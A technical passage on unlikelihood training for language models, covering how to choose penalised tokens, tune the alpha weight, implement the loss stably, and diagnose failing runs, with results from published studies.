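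When a whole program is labelled insecure, the label also covers many harmless tokens. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) pairs insecure programs with secure versions and finds that only 15.6 percent of the tokens in the insecure ones are relevant to security. In one example, the fault is that the code specifies version 1.0 of the encryption protocol TLS, which is outdated. Penalising every token would mostly penalise ordinary code, so the paper restricts its loss, a form of preference optimisation, to the relevant tokens. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) has the same aim but uses reinforcement learning. It warns that clipping, which limits the size of updates to keep training stable, can weaken the training signal on those tokens.

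Penalising a factual error may achieve little, even when the penalty falls on exactly the right tokens. If a model gives the wrong year for a battle, lowering that year's probability raises the probability of other years, most of which are also wrong. In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) train models on examples that contain an answer followed by a check of that answer. When the answer is false, they leave it out of the loss but still train on the check. Hallucination rates fell by between 9.7 and 53.3 percent across models, while recall fell by 0.4 to 5.7 percent.

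Wrong solutions to reasoning problems are harder to divide into correct and incorrect tokens, because they often contain pages of correct work. *Pivot-SD* (2026) applies the unlikelihood term only to selected "pivot" tokens of failed answers, which leaves valid syntax and correct algebra elsewhere untouched. *Negative Self-Distillation* uses a gate to select flawed tokens. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026), which trains agents by reinforcement learning, ranks the tokens of a failed run by entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and can keep only the highest-ranked fraction. A high-entropy token may still be correct, because entropy shows only that the model had a real choice. Pivot-SD may also penalise correct tokens, because it labels each pivot according to the final answer.

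The problem is easy to see in agents that call tools, because their runs divide into turns. *TRACE* (2026) estimates how much each turn helped or hurt, and it scored the six turns of one failed search +1.47, +0.13, +1.49, 0.00, −4.83 and −0.78. The fifth turn hurt the most, but a penalty on the whole run would also have discouraged the first and third, which helped. Such errors can add up to a bias against tools. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), tool-call tokens received negative credit overall in 404 of 500 training batches. This happens when failed attempts contain more tool-call tokens than successful ones, whether or not the calls caused the failure.

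*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) tested unlikelihood on bad tool calls, with poor results. On a domain that the models had not seen in training, the penalty lowered scores by 20.8 points. Negative preference optimisation, another penalty on unwanted outputs, lowered them by 12.4. One set of negative examples penalised adding items to a shopping cart one at a time. After unlikelihood training, success on tasks that required several items fell from 96 to 30 percent. Adding an item is a correct action, and the only fault was doing it repeatedly when a single call would do. The penalty also did not make the model more cautious. On 240 requests that needed no tool, the model without the penalty correctly declined 186 times, and the model trained with unlikelihood did so 159 times.

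In an earlier round of those experiments, models trained with two preference-based penalties left between 29 and 68 percent of their tool-call blocks unclosed. Good and bad calls both end with a closing marker, so a penalty on whole calls can easily teach a model to avoid the marker.

### Which tokens to mark

These cases suggest marking a token only if it is wrong given everything before it. One way to find such a token is to make the smallest correction that repairs the output and mark the first token that changes. In "take two bottles with a glass of water", the correction replaces "bottles" with "tablets", so "bottles" is the only candidate. The words before it could also begin good advice, and the words after it would be fine in the corrected sentence. If the sentence contains a second, independent error, the procedure can be repeated after the first is corrected, so that the second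 penalty is applied in a context without the first error. The corrected token can serve as the ground-truth token at the same position, so that training shifts probability to it from the wrong token.

When a checking program reports a fault only at the end, the token to penalise is the earliest one whose replacement would let the output pass. In a long agent run, that token may be in a single tool call, perhaps in one of its arguments. The call's name and closing marker should not be penalised if a correct call would contain them too.

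Some faults have no such token. A rude tone may run through a whole paragraph, and every step of an inefficient plan may be reasonable. In those cases, dropping the text from the loss, or putting the label in the context as conditional training does, is safer than penalising every token.

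## Choosing alpha

If the negative candidates are never correct, alpha changes only the speed of training. If they are sometimes correct, as earlier words in a text often are, a larger alpha also leaves the model's final probabilities further from the true frequencies, which raises perplexity.

### During training

With one negative candidate, an update changes the logit of an unmarked token i by −m p_i, where m = 1 − α p_neg/(1 − p_neg). The logit falls while m is positive and rises once m is negative:

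| p_neg | m at α = 0.5 | m at α = 1 | m at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.9 | −3.5 | −8 | −26 |

The change from falling to rising comes at p_neg = 1/(1 + α), which is 0.67, 0.5 and 0.25 for the three columns. Suppose the candidate has probability 0.5 and a nonsense token has probability 0.02. The update lowers the nonsense token's logit by 0.01 at α = 0.5 and raises it by 0.04 at α = 3. The −26 has a smaller effect than its size suggests, because it multiplies probabilities that add up to only 0.1.

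This side effect is temporary, because the logits of unmarked wrong tokens start to fall again once the candidate's probability drops below 1/(1 + α). The effect of α on the final probabilities matters more.

### At the end of training

Suppose that in contexts of a certain kind the candidate is the correct next token in a fraction q of cases, and that the loss penalises it in all the others. The list of earlier words treats a recurring name in this way. Assume also that it is the only candidate and that training can set the logits for these contexts freely. With p for the candidate's probability and q_i for the true frequency of each other token, the average combined loss is

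−q log p − Σ q_i log p_i − α(1 − q) log(1 − p).

For any given p, the middle part is smallest when the other tokens share the remaining 1 − p in proportion to their true frequencies. It then equals −(1 − q) log(1 − p) plus a constant, so the whole loss becomes

−q log p − (1 + α)(1 − q) log(1 − p) + constant.

This is the ordinary likelihood loss for a data set in which every case where the candidate is wrong counts 1 + α times. With α = 1, the model learns as if it had seen each of those cases twice. Setting the derivative to zero gives

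p/(1 − p) = [1/(1 + α)] · q/(1 − q), or equally p = q/(1 + α(1 − q)).

The candidate's odds end at its true odds divided by 1 + α, as the average update direction showed earlier for a character's name.

With α = 1, a token that is correct half the time ends at one third. The likelihood loss is then higher than that of a model with the true frequencies by 0.5 log(0.5/0.333) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.667), or about 0.06 nats. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) If every position were like this one, perplexity would be 6 percent higher. The general formula for the extra loss is log(1 + α(1 − q)) − (1 − q) log(1 + α). The table gives the candidate's final probability, with the extra loss in brackets:

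| True frequency q | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 (0.007) | 0.05 (0.018) | 0.03 (0.061) |
| 0.5 | 0.40 (0.020) | 0.33 (0.059) | 0.20 (0.223) |
| 0.9 | 0.86 (0.008) | 0.82 (0.026) | 0.69 (0.124) |

Halving alpha from 1 to 0.5 removes about two thirds of the harm from the unlikelihood term, because the harm grows with the square of alpha when alpha is small.

The same result shows that this bias preserves the proportions among the other tokens and raises each one's probability relative to the candidate by a factor of 1 + α. Greedy decoding therefore avoids a repeat with true frequency q whenever some unmarked token has a true frequency above q/(1 + α). At α = 1, that token only has to be more than half as common as the repeat.

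If the candidate is never correct, q is zero and the loss is −(1 + α) log(1 − p) plus a constant. Its minimum is at p = 0 for every alpha, including zero, so alpha changes only how fast p falls. If the other tokens already have the right proportions, small steps lower p 1 + α times as fast as with α = 0, so α = 1 halves the number of steps. The tokens that Zhang's automaton rejects are never correct, and penalizing them with α = 1 gave parsers an early lead that later shrank.

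In a third case, the loss penalises the candidate even where it is correct, for instance because the code does not remove the ground-truth token from the list. The factor on −log(1 − p) is then 1 − q + α, and the probability ends at q/(1 + α). With α = 1, a token that is always correct ends at 0.5.

### More than one candidate

In the averaged form of the loss from Welleck and colleagues, the weight on each of n candidates is α_c = αn. At a position with 200 candidates, code that averages the penalties therefore needs α = 200 to give the same loss as code that adds them with α = 1. An alpha from a published experiment is of little use unless the reader knows whether the code added or averaged the penalties.

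The count alone exaggerates the pressure, because a candidate that the model already considers improbable adds almost nothing. For many weak candidates, −log(1 − p_c) is close to p_c, so the weighted penalty is close to αM, where M is their total probability. If one of them is correct in a fraction Q of cases, the average loss is lowest when

Q = M + αM(1 − M).

With α = 1 and Q = 0.5, M ends at 0.29 for many weak candidates, compared with one third for a single candidate, and the extra loss is 0.094 nats instead of 0.059. Over all possible frequencies, the extra loss at α = 1 is at most 0.06 nats for a single candidate and at most about 0.14 nats for many weak ones.

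An alpha above 1 can also move probability from correct repeats to wrong tokens. Suppose a dialogue mentions Anna and Ben, and the next token is always one of the two names, equally often. Both are on the list of earlier words, so the loss penalises each name whenever the other is correct. If both have probability p, the average loss is −log p − α log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 1/(1 + α). Since p cannot exceed 0.5, the model gives each name the correct 0.5 if alpha is at most 1. At α = 1.5 each name gets 0.4, and the remaining 0.2 goes to tokens that never come next. At α = 3 those tokens get half of the probability.

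### What the penalty cost GPT-2

Lin and colleagues published the clearest sweep of alpha. They fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on Wikipedia articles, with every earlier token as a candidate, and kept the learning rate, batch size and sequence length the same throughout. These are their validation results, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Perplexity | Extra loss in nats | Repeated three-word runs | Distinct words |
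|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 13.17 | – | 0.428 | 16,700 |
| α = 0.5 | 14.91 | 0.12 | 0.348 | 18,000 |
| α = 1.0 | 16.52 | 0.23 | 0.289 | 19,100 |
| α = 1.5 | 19.63 | 0.40 | 0.205 | 22,000 |
| Human text | – | – | 0.032 | 27,600 |

The third column follows from the second. Repeated runs are the share of duplicates in greedy continuations of 100 tokens.

On the test set, α = 1 raised perplexity 21 percent, from 13.24 to 16.06, and lowered the share of repeated runs from 0.424 to 0.291. On the validation set, α = 1.5 reduced repetition further but raised perplexity to 49 percent above that of ordinary training. Even then, the model repeated itself about six times as much as people do. Sequence-level training reduces loops better than a large α in the penalty on earlier words.

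Raising α from 0.5 to 1.0 added 0.10 nats, and raising it from 1.0 to 1.5 added 0.17. The larger second increase fits the Anna and Ben example, in which correct repeats start to lose probability to nonsense above α = 1, but a single sweep can't confirm that explanation.

The derivation accounts for only part of these increases. At α = 1, the test-set increase is 0.19 nats, more than the maximum of 0.14 that the derivation gives for many weak candidates. At α = 0.5, the increase is over half of that at α = 1, whereas the single-candidate formula predicts about a third. The derivation assumes that training can set the logits in each context freely, but a real model uses the same weights for all contexts. Lowering the probability of "the" where it is wrong probably also lowers it where it is right. Training may also have stopped before reaching the minimum.

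The same alpha can raise perplexity by quite different amounts in different experiments. Lin and colleagues took α = 1 from earlier work by Welleck and colleagues as a moderate strength. When they tested their fine-tuned models on other kinds of text, perplexity had risen by 21 percent on news articles and 8 percent on film reviews. In the earlier work, token-level training raised it by only 5 percent. Welleck and colleagues had started from an untrained model and used much longer sequences. Longer sequences mean longer candidate lists, so one would have expected a larger increase in their experiment.

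The experiments on summarising news and describing images used α = 0.5. In the image task, the penalty raised the score for overlap with human descriptions from 10.5 to 14.7. Blocking repeated three-word runs during generation raised the ordinary model's score to 22.8, while the penalised model reached 22.3 with the same blocking. A sweep over α that leaves out blocking, which needs no extra training, can make the penalty look more useful than it is.

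### Values from other experiments

Published values of alpha range from 0.0001 to 1,000, mostly because the losses differ. The value of 1,000 comes from Li and colleagues' experiment on overused words, where alpha is multiplied by a small weight for each word. In the earlier example that weight was about 0.012, so an alpha of 1,000 gives an effective weight of only 12.

| α | Effective weight on such a word | Share of the most frequent words | Perplexity | Preferred to the ordinary model in conversation |
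|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 48% | 11.4 | Not significantly |
| 10 | 0.12 | 46% | 11.9 | Yes |
| 100 | 1.2 | 43% | 12.5 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 12 | 40% | 14.4 | Not significantly |

The model trained with α = 1,000 matched human use of the most frequent words, but judges did not significantly prefer it to the ordinary model. They did prefer the models trained with α = 10 and α = 100. Tuning alpha only to correct word frequency would therefore have led to the wrong choice.

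The lowest value comes from *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, which trains on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model had these scores on two contests:

| α | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.0% | 27.1% |
| 0.0001 | 35.4% | 26.7% |
| 0.0003 | 26.7% | 15.0% |
| 0.0005 | 30.2% | 24.8% |

The middle of the three positive values tried did worst on both contests, so differences between runs probably explain much of the pattern. The smallest did best of the three, about as well as no penalty. Over six benchmarks, the penalty lowered average accuracy from 26.2 to 25.6 percent for the smaller model and from 38.8 to 37.0 percent for the one with 7 billion parameters. After a later stage of reinforcement learning, the smaller model scored slightly higher with the penalty than without it (29.0 against 28.4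 percent), and the larger model scored the same either way.

Long answers are a good reason to use a tiny alpha in such a setting. Suppose half of the training solutions are wrong and the model cannot tell which. By the earlier formula for labelled sentences, the probability of a harmless token that always follows its context ends at 1/(1 + α), which is 0.99 at α = 0.01. The model's answers on the 2024 contest averaged about 15,700 tokens. If most of those tokens were of this kind, unrestricted sampling would pick a wrong token about 155 times per answer at α = 0.01, but only once or twice at α = 0.0001.

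Penalising fewer tokens is better than shrinking alpha. *Pivot-SD* also learns from failed solutions, but it gives the penalty its own weight and applies it to only ten tokens of each. Its model generates text by filling in masked positions, and the ten tokens are those that most reduced the model's uncertainty about the rest. On one set of math problems, accuracy was 32.2 percent when the model trained only on the selected tokens of correct solutions, and 37.5 percent when the penalty on failed solutions was added. Accuracy was 35.0 percent when both losses covered all the masked positions at the selected steps.

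In *Mutual Exclusivity Training and Primitive Augmentation to Induce Compositionality* (2022), an unlikelihood term averaged over all the words of a wrong output was too strong and led to very bad results. A smaller weight helped, but the term still did worse than a penalty on the probability of the whole sentence. A model can satisfy that penalty by changing only a few words.

### A procedure for tuning alpha

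1. Count how often the candidates are correct. On text that the model has not trained on, apply the candidate rule without removing the ground-truth token, and record how often that token is on the list. If it never is, alpha cannot bias the final probabilities under the assumptions above, and the main gain to expect is speed. If it often is, the formula for p gives a first estimate of the bias.

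2. Train a model with alpha at zero on the same data and for the same number of likelihood updates. If a simple measure at generation time might fix the fault, such as sampling or blocking repeats, test it on this model too.

3. Choose a starting value. For candidates that are never correct, 1 is reasonable. For lists of earlier words, about 0.3 is safer, since 0.5 was already costly for GPT-2. If the loss penalises whole texts that are mostly harmless, shorten the candidate list first. If that is impossible, start at 0.0001 or below. These values assume that the loss adds up the penalties at each position.

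4. Hold everything else fixed: the candidate rule, the choice between adding and averaging, the sequence length, the learning rate, the batch size and the decoding settings. In sequence-level training, fix the share of updates that use the penalty as well, because it acts as a second alpha. Welleck and colleagues used one half.

5. Measure the fault in text that the model generates, and measure perplexity with the likelihood term alone. The combined loss is no use for comparing runs, since its scale changes with alpha. Add a test of the task itself, such as accuracy or a blind comparison by people. It also helps to track the average probability of ground-truth tokens that are on the candidate list before the code removes them, because the bias appears there first.

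6. Change alpha by a factor of about three at a time. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes such a search for a related method, with three to five random seeds per setting. It tried weights from 0.003 to 1 and usually found the best results between 0.1 and 0.2. Higher weights hurt the average reward too much, and lower ones did little against bad outputs. If the best value is at the edge of the range, extend the range.

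7. Decide before the sweep how much perplexity or accuracy the fix is worth, and stop raising alpha when a run exceeds that limit or when the fault no longer shrinks by more than the difference between seeds. With a limit of 15 percent on perplexity, only α = 0.5 would have passed in the GPT-2 sweep. Among the values that pass, take the smallest one that reduces the fault enough. If none does, change the candidates, because a larger alpha would also strengthen the penalty on correct tokens.

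## Implementing the loss and recognising a failing run

Token-level training needs only one forward pass through the network. The logits that give the likelihood term also give the probability of every negative candidate, so the only extra work is to build the candidate lists and add up the penalties. For one training sequence, with the earlier tokens as candidates, the computation is:

```
x = token ids of the sequence, numbered 0 to T
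z = logits from one forward pass over x[0..T-1], in 32-bit precision
excluded = {padding and other special tokens}
total = 0
count = 0

for t from 0 to T-1:
    target = x[t+1]
    if target is padding: skip this position
    likelihood = logsumexp(z[t]) - z[t][target]

    C = set(x[0..t])                          # counts each token once
    C = C without target and excluded

    penalty = 0
    for c in C:
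        rest = logsumexp(z[t] without entry c)
        penalty += softplus(z[t][c] - rest)   # equals -log(1 - p_c)

    total += likelihood + alpha * penalty
    count += 1

loss = total / count
```

Here logsumexp(z) is log Σ exp(z_j) and softplus(a) is log(1 + e^a). Most deep learning libraries provide both.

### Building the candidate list

Using a list instead of the set would penalise a word once for each time it has occurred, so two occurrences would double alpha for that word. Jiang and colleagues deliberately keep duplicates in their own loss, so code adapted from theirs needs to remove them.

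The set of penalised tokens has to include x[t], the token the model has just read. If the set stops at x[t-1], the loss does not penalise an immediate repeat such as "two two".

The loss should exclude padding, the filler that brings short sequences up to a common length, both as a target and as a candidate. Other special tokens also need care as candidates. For example, a chat transcript has a marker at the end of every turn. From the second turn on, that marker would be a candidate at almost every position, and the model would learn to keep generating text instead of ending its turn. If a training sequence contains several documents, the candidate set should start afresh with each one.

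A batched version often stores the candidates in a table with one entry per position and vocabulary token. With 8 sequences of 4,096 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, this takes 4.9 gigabytes at one byte per entry. Every candidate occurs in the sequence itself, so the code can instead look up only that sequence's 4,096 tokens at each position and keep the first occurrence of each. This needs 134 million entries instead of 4.9 billion.

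The last line divides by the number of real positions. When training splits a batch over several devices, the count has to cover all of them, or tokens on a device with short sequences get more weight. Dividing by the number of candidates as well would change the meaning of alpha.

Sequence-level training needs a second pass. The model first generates a continuation without recording gradients, then processes it again with gradients switched on. Dividing the loss by the number of generated tokens is safer than dividing by the number of marked ones. If a 100-token continuation has 50 marked tokens, dividing by the marked ones gives each a weight of 1/50, but once training has reduced them to a single repeat, that repeat gets a weight of 1.

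### Computing log(1 − p) when p is close to 1

Computing the penalty directly, by taking the logarithm of 1 − p with p from the softmax, fails on the model's most confident mistakes. Just below 1, 32-bit numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so a probability within half that distance of 1 rounds to exactly 1, and the penalty becomes infinite. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, the spacing is 0.004, so every probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1.

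The pseudocode avoids the subtraction. The softmax denominator cancels in the odds p_c/(1 − p_c), which leaves exp(z_c) divided by the sum of the other exponentials. The log odds are therefore the candidate's logit minus the logsumexp of the remaining logits, and the penalty is log(1 + e^L), where L stands for the log odds. The table compares this with the subtraction, assuming that each format stores p as accurately as it can:

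| Log odds of the candidate | Exact penalty | From 1 − p, 32-bit | From 1 − p, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.007 | 5.007 | 4.852 |
| 10 | 10.000 | 10.000 | infinite |
| 15 | 15.000 | 15.026 | infinite |
| 20 | 20.000 | infinite | infinite |

An infinite penalty also ruins the gradient, because automatic differentiation multiplies 1/(1 − p), which is infinite, by p(1 − p), which is zero. The result is "not a number", and one update spreads it through the weights.

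The result can also be not a number (NaN) at positions where the model's prediction is correct. Some code computes −log(1 − p) for the whole vocabulary and then multiplies by a mask of ones and zeros. If the model assigns probability 1 to the ground-truth token, that token's entry is infinite, and multiplying it by the mask's zero gives NaN. The code has to use the mask to set p to zero for all non-candidates before taking the logarithm.

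Computing a separate logsumexp for each of several hundred candidates is slow. At most one token per position can have a probability above one half, so the code can apply the exact formula to the most probable token and use the library function log1p(−p), which is accurate for small p, for the rest. The total-mass form of the loss is simpler because it needs only one logsumexp over the candidates and one over all other tokens.

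Many programmers keep the penalty finite by clamping 1 − p to a small minimum such as 10⁻⁵. For any p above 0.99999, the penalty is then a constant 11.5, so its gradient is zero when it should be close to its maximum. Tokens deep inside a repetition loop have such probabilities, and in sequence-level training no likelihood term acts on them either. With the exact formula and logits that move freely, a candidate at 0.99999 falls to one half within roughly 6 to 13 units of step size. With the clamp, the penalty at the candidate's own position never lowers its probability. Adding a small constant inside the logarithm weakens the gradient similarly.

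Welleck and colleagues published their code, which uses the Fairseq toolkit. Anyone who reuses it, or a later implementation, should first check whether the code clamps 1 − p or adds a constant to it.

Two quick tests catch most mistakes. The first uses the headache example with one candidate, where "tablets", "bottles", "pills" and "spoons" had probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.15 and 0.05. With the logarithms of these as logits and α = 1, the software should return derivatives of −1.1, +1.2, −0.075 and −0.025. The second test uses logits of 20, 0, 0 and 0, with the first token as the candidate. The unlikelihood term should be 18.90, with derivatives of +1 for the candidate and −1/3 for each other token.

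### A learning rate that is too high

Even when the code is correct, too high a learning rate can produce a bad model. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles, with 48,500 steps of token-level training followed by 1,500 steps of sequence-level training. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which suited all their other methods, the sequence-level stage produced text full of ungrammatical repetition, with the same token several times in a row. They had to lower the rate to 10⁻⁶.

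At the lower rate, the loss reduced the share of repeated 4-grams under greedy decoding to 14.4 percent, compared with 33.9 percent for token-level training alone and 50.9 percent for ordinary training. Perplexity was 18.9 for both penalised models and 18.0 for the ordinary one.

Jiang and colleagues do not explain the failure. One plausible cause is that the unlikelihood term raises the probability of whichever token the model already ranks second. A small step breaks the loop, but one that is too large could make the second choice dominant in many contexts at once, and the model would repeat that token instead. Jiang and colleagues also used batches of only four sequences, which makes each step noisier.

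Lowering alpha is a poor substitute for lowering the learning rate. Jiang and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If every gradient came from the penalty, multiplying the penalty by 0.1 would hardly change the updates. When penalty updates alternate with likelihood updates, alpha shifts the balance between them, but only lowering the learning rate shrinks both.

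### Pressure on confident, harmless tokens

*Negative Self-Distillation* is built around the danger of penalising commas and other tokens that the model is rightly sure of. Its method trains a model on its own solutions to math problems, without correct answers:

1. The model solves a problem.
2. It then writes a prompt describing a student with a bad habit that would spoil this particular solution, such as skipping a check.
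3. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the solution with only the problem as context, which gives each token a reference probability p_ref.
4. The same copy reads it again with the bad-habit prompt added. This is the negative teacher, and it gives each token a probability p_teacher.
5. The gate for each token is G = max(0, p_teacher − p_ref), so only tokens that the bad habit makes more probable receive a penalty.

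With p for the probability under the model in training, the loss for one token is

G/(2 − p) + α p_ref log(p_ref/p).

The first part replaces G times −log(1 − p). Applying the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), to −log(1 − p) gives 1/(2 − p), which rises only from 0.5 to 1 as p goes from 0 to 1. The second part is an anchor that holds the model near its starting point. Alpha is the anchor's weight here, and the paper sets it to 0.01.

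The derivative with respect to the token's own logit is G p for the standard penalty and G p(1 − p)/(2 − p)² for the bounded one. Divided by G, they compare as follows:

| p | Standard penalty | Bounded penalty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.111 | 4.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.074 | 12 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 102 |

The bounded penalty pushes hardest at p = 2/3, and its push falls to zero at p = 1. It is also at least four times weaker at every p, so part of its effect is the same as using a smaller weight.

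According to the paper's main text, the standard penalty causes gradient explosions, but the gradient derived in the appendix is G p, which cannot exceed 1. This is consistent with the bound for a single candidate. The sounder objection, also in the appendix, is that the penalty puts nearly maximal pressure on words the model needs. Such words are common. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* that about 72 percent of the tokens generated by a Qwen3-1.7B model had probabilities above 0.9.

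Suppose a comma has p = 0.99, p_ref = 0.98 and p_teacher = 0.99, so that random variation opens the gate to 0.01. The bounded penalty lowers the comma's logit by 0.000097 and the anchor raises it by α p_ref(1 − p), or 0.000098, so the two nearly cancel. The standard penalty would lower it by 0.0099, about a hundred times the anchor's upward push. For a hasty "therefore" with p and p_ref both at 0.3 and p_teacher at 0.6, the bounded penalty lowers the logit by 0.022, ten times the anchor's upward push.

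The anchor favours tokens that are already probable, even when the model and the reference agree. The paper describes it as an estimate of the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, so in that case it should leave the logits unchanged on average. Instead, averaged over the model's own samples, it moves a token's logit by α p(p − S), where p is the token's probability and S is the sum of the squared probabilities. Dividing the term by p, with this divisor held constant in the gradient, removes the bias.

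Across seven math benchmarks, the method raised average accuracy by 2.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 7.5 for Qwen3-4B and 6.0 for Qwen3-8B, with long reasoning mode switched off. With that mode on, Qwen3-4B gained 3.0 points on average, and more than half of that gain came from a 12-point rise on one benchmark.

These gains support the method as a whole better than they support its explanation. The paper compares the two penalties by their losses and gradients on 100 training samples, which doesn't show how much accuracy the bounded form adds. The gate is also only a partial filter. On average it gave style tokens 2.6 to 3.5 times as much weight as tokens that carry the mathematics, although two alternatives did worse, at 3.9 and 5.4 times. Training worked nearly as well when a random Wikipedia passage replaced the bad-habit prompt. Such a passage contains no flawed reasoning, so the gate may be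 selecting something other than bad habits, perhaps tokens that any distraction makes more likely.

Without the anchor, training of Qwen3-4B collapsed partway through. The divergence from the starting model swung up and down, and the average gate rose at first, then dropped steeply around step 120. The penalty also fell significantly, but this didn't indicate improvement as it normally would, because the model had drifted so far that the gate no longer measured anything useful.

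Cao and colleagues come to a different view of confident tokens. They use on-policy distillation, and their loss for a sampled token is

−p_T log p − (1 − p_T) log(1 − p),

where p_T is the teacher's probability for that token. The second part is an unlikelihood term with weight 1 − p_T, and the derivative of the whole with respect to the token's logit is p − p_T. In their main experiment, this raised the share of the gradient that went to tokens above 0.9 from 2.4 to 46.5 percent, and average accuracy on five math benchmarks rose from 44.4 to 51.8 percent. Gains with three other pairs of models were between 1.0 and 2.1 points. The improvement in the main experiment remained when they scaled the loss to give the same initial gradient size as the method it replaced.

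The disagreement over how strongly to penalise confident tokens is smaller than it seems. Strong pressure helps when a reliable signal identifies which confident tokens are wrong. Cao and colleagues' loss gets this signal from a teacher, so if the model gives a comma a probability of 0.99 and the teacher does too, the derivative is zero. A bounded penalty is a sensible precaution when the labels are rough, but it is a bad choice against repetition loops, because the confident tokens there are the real errors and the bounded gradient on them has almost vanished.

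### What the logit formulas leave out

The update directions in the earlier sections leave out the fact that all tokens and contexts share the same weights. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024), Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland give a formula for the consequences, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies to models that refuse harmless requests. If a model takes a small training step on context x, the log-probabilities in another context x′ change by approximately

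−η A(x′) K(x′, x) g(x),

where η is the learning rate. The last factor, g, is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits at x, which is all that the earlier sections computed. K describes how a push on the logits at x carries over to the logits at x′, and it tends to be large when the network represents the two contexts in similar ways. A subtracts the probability-weighted average change, as the softmax requires.

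In the network's last layer, each logit is the dot product of a token's embedding (a list of numbers that belongs to the token) and a hidden vector that represents the context. Suppose training changes only the embeddings. A step on hidden vector h then changes the logits at hidden vector h′ by the same update direction, scaled by the dot product of h and h′. If the headache context's hidden vector has half as large a dot product with the vector for "For the picnic bring two" as it has with itself, the penalty lowers the logit of "bottles" half as much in the picnic context, where "bottles" is a good word. Ordinary training will raise that logit again only if the data contains texts about picnics.

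Changing the hidden vector has a different side effect, because it moves tokens with similar embeddings together. Suppose the embeddings are fixed at (1, 0) for "bottles", (0.96, 0.28) for "tablets" and (−1, 0) for "spoons", and training changes only the hidden vector. "Bottles" is again the candidate, "tablets" the ground truth, and α is 1. For a small step, the logits change as follows per unit of step size:

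| Token | Probability | Penalty only, by the formula | Penalty only, actual | Combined loss, by the formula | Combined loss, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tablets | 0.5 | +0.333 | −0.115 | +0.833 | +0.097 |
| bottles | 0.4 | −0.400 | −0.147 | −0.800 | +0.033 |
| spoons | 0.1 | +0.067 | +0.147 | −0.033 | −0.033 |

With the penalty alone, lowering the probability of "bottles" also lowers that of "tablets", at a rate of 0.007, because their embeddings are nearly the same. The probability of "spoons", the nonsense answer, rises at a rate of 0.025. When the likelihood term is added, "tablets" gains probability and both wrong answers lose it, even though the logit of "bottles" goes up. In a real model the embeddings also change, which restores some of the push that the formula predicts. The amount depends on the model and has to be measured.

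### Evidence from other losses

This side effect has been most severe in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of a preferred and a rejected response. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose. They call this likelihood displacement, and it can make a model less safe. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, its refusal rate dropped from 74.4 to 33.4 percent.

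They trace displacement to similar embeddings, as in the three-token example. For longer responses, they score similarity by summing each response's hidden vectors, taking the dot product of the two sums, and subtracting the squared length of the preferred response's sum. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals and worked better than adding a likelihood term to the loss.

Razin and colleagues did not test unlikelihood. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can improve while both lose probability. The combined loss in token-level unlikelihood training rewards p* directly. The warning applies more strongly to sequence-level training and to penalties on whole bad texts, where the penalised positions have no ground-truth token. Their filtering result also suggests that a likelihood term elsewhere in the training data may not be enough.

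A related failure is Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect, in which penalising a token raises the probability of the most probable token more than any other. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, this can make both preferred and rejected responses less probable, and the model may start to repeat itself more. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read images as well as text, finds the squeezing effect under DPO when the rejected response is already very improbable. Unlikelihood should be less prone to squeezing in that case, because its gradient on the logit of a candidate with probability 0.001 is only 0.001, whereas the gradient of a penalty on log p would be 0.999. This is a prediction from the gradients, since both sets of results concern preference training.

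A milder version occurs in reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to a question, then raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the rest. Deng, Ren and colleagues, in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025), found that the probability of correct answers sometimes barely rose or even fell. For a small Qwen model on math problems, most of the penalised answers in these cases were almost correct or wrong only in format. Reducing the penalty on tokens whose hidden vectors resembled those of correct answers lessened the problem and improved accuracy under greedy decoding. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) links the same effect to training collapse in agents that use search tools. Its theorem identifies two kinds of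 wrong answer that worsen the effect, those that are already improbable under the model and those that resemble correct answers. Only the second kind should also worsen it under unlikelihood loss, because that loss pushes less on improbable tokens.

Of the failures described here, only the one at a high learning rate occurred with the standard unlikelihood loss, and the collapse without an anchor occurred with a modified form of it. These studies did not test whether unlikelihood training causes displacement or squeezing, but both are easy to monitor.

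### What to log

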